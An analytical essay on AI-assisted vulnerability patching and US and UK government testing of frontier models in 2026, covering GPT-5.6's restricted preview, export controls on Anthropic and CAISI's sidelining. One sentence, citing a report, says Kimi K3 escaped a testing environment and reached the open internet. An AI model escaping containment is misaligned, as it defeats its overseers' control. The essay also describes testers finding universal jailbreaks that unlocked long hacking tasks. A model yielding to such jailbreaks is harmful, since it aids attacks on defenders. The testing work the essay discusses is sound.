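The Patch the Planet figures show the gap between finding issues and fixing them most clearly. Some of the gap is due to timing, since five days is not long to write, review and merge a patch, and some of the issues may not have needed one. But the effort was also unusually large. Trail of Bits assigned its entire security research organisation and worked across 19 projects, and few open-source projects could arrange that much help for themselves.

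The Codex Security figure is much bigger and harder to interpret. OpenAI said the tool had scanned 30,000 codebases, so 500,000 fixes is an average of about 17 per codebase. Without the total number of findings, nobody can calculate what share had been fixed. The figure also does not separate dangerous flaws from trivial ones.

The Firefox case has the best outside support. GPT-5.5 helped find the flaw, and Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays hackers for working exploits. Five of the six Firefox entries then withdrew, probably because several contestants had been relying on the same flaw. If so, skilled people already knew how to exploit it before the patch. This is evidence that GPT-5.5, the general model, is useful, but not that GPT-5.5-Cyber is.

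In dnsmasq, other people's work also confirmed what OpenAI's tool had flagged. Four matches out of six is a good result, but it doesn't include the number of false alarms the tool raised.

Evidence from outside the AI companies suggests that defenders were patching much more by the autumn. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month, and that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. His figure includes patches for flaws that people found without AI. *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* (Witts, 2026) reports that Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said in June that the British government was using the latest models to find flaws that would once have taken "weeks or months" to discover.

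### Did early access give defenders a lead?

Early access is supposed to let defenders fix flaws before attackers have models that can find them, and this worked on a small scale with Firefox. Browsers suit the strategy well because one company can write the patch and most copies update automatically.

Most software is slower to fix. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, urged organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers flaws that had stayed hidden for years, according to The Record. A published patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. As defenders find and patch more flaws, other organisations therefore have more updates to install quickly.

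Rushing to patch can also do harm. By late November, Johnson reports, US policymakers were concentrating on outages that seemed to come partly from mass patching of flaws found with AI. Dave Chismon, another senior NCSC official, argued in September that this risk makes AI more useful to attackers, at least for now. An attacker's program gets a clear signal when an exploit works, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. A defender's program often lacks such a signal and acts on the live systems it is supposed to protect. Because a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the same disruption as an attack, a person has to approve the change and take responsibility for it.

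OpenAI said in its May launch post that security companies can use its models to write firewall rules that block likely attacks while customers wait for a patch. This gives organisations that pay for such services more time to patch, although the rules can also break things, as Chismon warned.

The other objection is that cheap open models will catch up. UK AISI roughly estimates the gap at four to seven months, so a lead that began with the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview on 7 May would end between early September and early December. But attackers did not need to wait for open models to catch up. Loui's examples involved older models, and the NCSC saw no new weaknesses being exploited.

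The head start therefore helps most against attacks that require a new flaw in well-defended software. It helps much less when an organisation has an unpatched server or a forgotten password, which an older model can find in minutes. The NCSC said that established good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The FBI recommended that organisations also run automated attacks on their own networks to find weaknesses before criminals do. For that work, wide access to a reasonably good model matters more than early access to the best one. This supports OpenAI's case for opening Trusted Access to thousands of defenders more than the case for a small preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber.

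It is hard to tell how many attacks the early patching prevented. If attackers rarely exploited new flaws in the autumn, defenders may have already fixed the important ones, or older flaws may have still worked well enough. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency, compared the years ahead to a forest fire, which does widespread damage but also clears the brush that feeds later fires.

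## What the government did with early access after May 2026

Federal officials had early access to OpenAI's models under agreements that left each release decision to the company. There is no public sign that CAISI's testing changed the release of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.5-Cyber. In June, however, the administration restricted two companies' newest models, asking OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 and ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign users.

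### The executive order of 2 June

Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May, with technology executives present, but cancelled the event because he disliked the text. According to PBS, he told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributes the delay to infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the testing programme should be. Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that it cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30.

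In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director would then decide, after consulting other officials, which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". In the same 60 days, the agencies were to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early.

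The order places the 30 days before a model's release to trusted partners, so the government could examine a model like GPT-5.5-Cyber before its first vetted users had it. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the 30 days as coming before the wider release, which is a later stage. The order sets no waiting period between release to trusted partners and release to the general public.

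Trump also wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This stops agencies from using the framework as a legal basis for such requirements, but it doesn't ban them, and another clause preserves the powers that departments already have by law. These include the Commerce Department's power over exports, which it used against Anthropic the same month.

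The order does not name CAISI. The lead agencies must consult the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body in the Commerce Department, but only as one of several offices. OpenAI published a proposal the same day for CAISI's civilian scientists to oversee frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). The choice of agency affects what outsiders can learn, because CAISI had a record of publishing scores and the NSA's process would be classified.

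Other parts of the order dealt with the shortage of people to fix flaws. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate finding vulnerabilities and distributing patches. The Department of Homeland Security was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) doubted that the administration could oversee AI risks after gutting the agencies involved.

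### GPT-5.6 and the request to OpenAI

On 24 June Sam Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. The next day Axios reported that the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy had asked OpenAI to limit the first release to a small set of government-approved partners. No American AI company had received such a request before a launch.

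The source said the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. In a CNN report carried by Hiru News, a source said OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos. Officials had already previewed what it could do, so early access probably helped prompt the request. It is unclear whether officials relied on CAISI's measurements or on OpenAI's account.

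Outside testers disagreed about how much more capable GPT-5.6 was than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released without any such limit. Irregular rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, at most slightly above GPT-5.5. UK AISI found a larger gain. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in the institute's tests, Sol completed The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. The White House did not publish a threshold, so outsiders could not check whether GPT-5.6 had crossed one.

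Altman told employees in a memo that OpenAI had made clear to the government that a limited rollout was "not our preferred long term model". He hoped to release GPT-5.6 more widely a couple of weeks later. OpenAI opened the preview on 26 June. It said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had done so at the government's request, for trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". This is a weaker description than the one Axios' source gave, since officials can know who is on a list without having approved it. OpenAI added that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others who needed them.

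During the preview, CAISI tested the model further and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to a source who spoke to Axios. On 7 July OpenAI announced the general release for 9 July. The source said the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

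The official was probably right about the law. OpenAI did not claim that anyone had forced it to wait, and it described the preview as the surest way to a broad release within weeks. But OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than advice, because Lutnick had reportedly wanted agencies to approve the model, and Anthropic had just taken its best models off the market under a Commerce Department directive.

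The request delayed the general release by at least 13 days, counting from the start of the preview. Whether CAISI's findings affected the date is much less certain. Before the preview began, Altman had predicted that the general release would follow the preview by about two weeks, and it did. CAISI may have found nothing serious, or OpenAI may have quickly fixed the problems CAISI found.

The system card does not settle this, because it never mentions CAISI. OpenAI had summarised CAISI's work in the GPT-5.5 card and did not explain why it left CAISI out of the new one. The government tester in the new card is UK AISI, which found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing, often within hours. Some of them let the model work through long tasks such as finding flaws and writing exploits. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks UK AISI reported, and it released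 the model even though the institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

UK AISI's findings therefore led to repairs but did not delay the launch. The extra time may have helped with other repairs. Four private testing firms began work on 3 June and continued for more than a month, into the preview. OpenAI said it had dealt with all their findings before the launch.

### The export controls on Anthropic

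Anthropic released a public version of Mythos with additional guardrails in the second week of June, Gizmodo reports. Later that month, the Commerce Department banned foreigners from using the company's Mythos and Fable models, according to Axios. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to other countries and can also cover foreigners inside the United States.

Anthropic responded by taking the models offline for every customer, probably because it had no quick way to tell which users were banned based on their nationality. In late June the dispute was still unresolved and some Anthropic employees could not use the company's most advanced models, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

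OpenAI kept its partners, negotiated with officials and had its models on general sale within two weeks, while Anthropic lost its whole market for the models at once. If the administration really considered GPT-5.6 on par with Mythos, hacking ability cannot explain the difference in treatment. OpenAI began discussing its release with officials before Anthropic withdrew its models, and this cooperation may have helped it. Anthropic was also in court with the government over military uses of its models. The reports point to fears about hacking as the reason for the controls and do not link the controls to a test result.

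The controls were compulsory, but they did not amount to a mandatory testing system. A testing law would normally specify in advance which models it covers and what developers must do before release, but this directive came after Anthropic had released its model.

### CAISI loses its director and its public voice

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented the executive order. Gizmodo, which relayed the story, said the officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. Some people in the administration complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

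The officials in charge of that new group were also at odds. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Cairncross's head of policy was planning to leave. While the White House was asking OpenAI to wait, it had not decided who in the government should judge a model.

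Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected to the pause in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He welcomed the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the agency and to publish where possible. He argued that published findings help later researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

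CAISI did publish assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July. The pause may have been meant mainly for reports on American models, or officials may have made exceptions. Both assessments included scores for American models as a comparison, though.

Chris Fall resigned as CAISI's director on 20 July, three months after taking the job. A Commerce Department official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks.

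Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, gave a harsher account in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He wrote that the White House had reportedly ousted both Fall and Collin Burns, though the Axios story he cites for Fall's departure describes a resignation. Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the two departures, the removal of the May announcement from the department's website and the block on CAISI's reports. He also asked whether CAISI would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda, as Trump's AI Action Plan required. CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing the results of those tests. Khanna asked for answers by 1 September.

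CAISI still had no permanent director on 8 November, almost 16 weeks after Fall resigned. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that its staff were reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about their independence. The White House had been fighting one of the companies whose models CAISI tests and negotiating with another. CAISI's tests could still be sound, but without published results, no outsider could check whether these conflicts and negotiations affected them.

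### Kimi K3, a test the developer did not control

The July assessment of Kimi K3 shows how much a government tester can publish without giving attackers a method. UK AISI and CAISI published the model's name, the benchmarks, the scores and the computing limit (100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 fell six steps short of Kimi K3's average. The institutes also reported that four closed models already available to the public had completed the whole attack, the best of them in six and seven of ten attempts.

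They also estimated each model's overall hacking ability on a single scale, where 400 points mean a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. If a model with an even chance of solving a task were 400 points stronger, its odds would be ten to one, or about 91%. Most models' estimates drew on several kinds of test, but Kimi K3's used only ExploitBench because of how the model was hosted, so the institutes warned that it was less certain.

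Readers of the assessment can therefore see what the testers measured and dispute it. They can't do the same with CAISI's work on GPT-5.5-Cyber, even though OpenAI was a willing partner and Moonshot AI was a foreign company outside the announced agreements.

The institutes published their findings on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an online service and four days before it was due to release the weights. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. Under an agreement like OpenAI's, Moonshot might have fixed the safeguards privately before the launch. In this case, the institutes could only warn people. Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed, and cannot recall the copies.

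The warning still had some value because defenders learned, before the weights were released, that a downloadable model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. UK AISI planned to run its usual set of tests when it had the weights. But the July assessment did not cover every risk. Khanna's letter cites a Wired report that Kimi K3 escaped from a testing environment in August and reached the open internet.

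### Voluntary tests, binding tests or neither

Supporters of voluntary, confidential testing can argue that companies share more when they control what becomes public. A company might withhold unguarded models or notes on known weaknesses if it expected details about them to be published. Such testing can also draw on classified knowledge of real attackers and needs no new law. The GPT-5.6 case supports part of this argument, since OpenAI accepted a delay it disliked and sent its own experts to help the testers.

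But the same case shows how little the public learns from this arrangement. Outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI found a serious flaw in GPT-5.6, found nothing or ran out of time. Withholding a score is much harder to defend than withholding a working jailbreak. OpenAI itself disclosed that UK AISI kept breaking its safeguards, and it did so without publishing the methods.

Voluntary testing is also fragile. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the American system for vetting models "has little influence over real outcomes", and points to how easily the White House sidelined CAISI. A law could protect CAISI's right to publish but could not guarantee it good staff or a director.

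The strongest argument for binding tests with published results comes from comparing OpenAI with Anthropic. Officials apparently considered the two companies' models equally dangerous, yet one company got a polite request and the other lost its customers. If a rule had been set in advance, both would have known what the government wanted, and outsiders could have seen whether it treated them alike.

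A binding rule needs a standard, and GPT-5.6 shows how hard it would be to write one. If the law had required safeguards that no tester could break with a universal jailbreak, UK AISI's findings would have blocked the model's release. Such a law would probably block every other strong model too, since OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model. A less ambitious law could require access for testers and publication of the main results but leave the release decision to the company, which would avoid giving a veto to an agency that ABC News calls "tiny". Neither law would have kept Kimi K3's weights off the internet, because Moonshot released them from China.

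Others want the government to stay out of release decisions. A lawyer for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, told The National (2026) that the intervention over GPT-5.6 was a "power grab". OpenAI made the more practical complaint that defenders have to wait while attackers do not. The release of Kimi K3 lends this some support, because Moonshot made a capable model with weak safeguards available to anyone only weeks after the White House had held back an American one. But Kimi K3 was far weaker than the restricted models at writing exploits, so no open model could replace them for the most dangerous work that summer.

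Leaving release decisions to companies also means relying on their own tests. OpenAI put substantial resources into testing GPT-5.6. After it strengthened the safeguards, the success rate of the best universal jailbreak from its automated search fell from 10% to zero, but UK AISI continued to find other universal jailbreaks. Outside testers evidently catch problems that a careful developer misses, and a developer under commercial pressure has less reason to want release to wait for those testers than do the hospitals and utilities that would suffer from an attack.

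These cases are a stronger argument for mandatory access and published results than for a government veto. A publication rule would have required CAISI to name the version of GPT-5.5-Cyber it tested, describe the tasks and report the scores. UK AISI and CAISI did all three for Kimi K3 within a week of its release.
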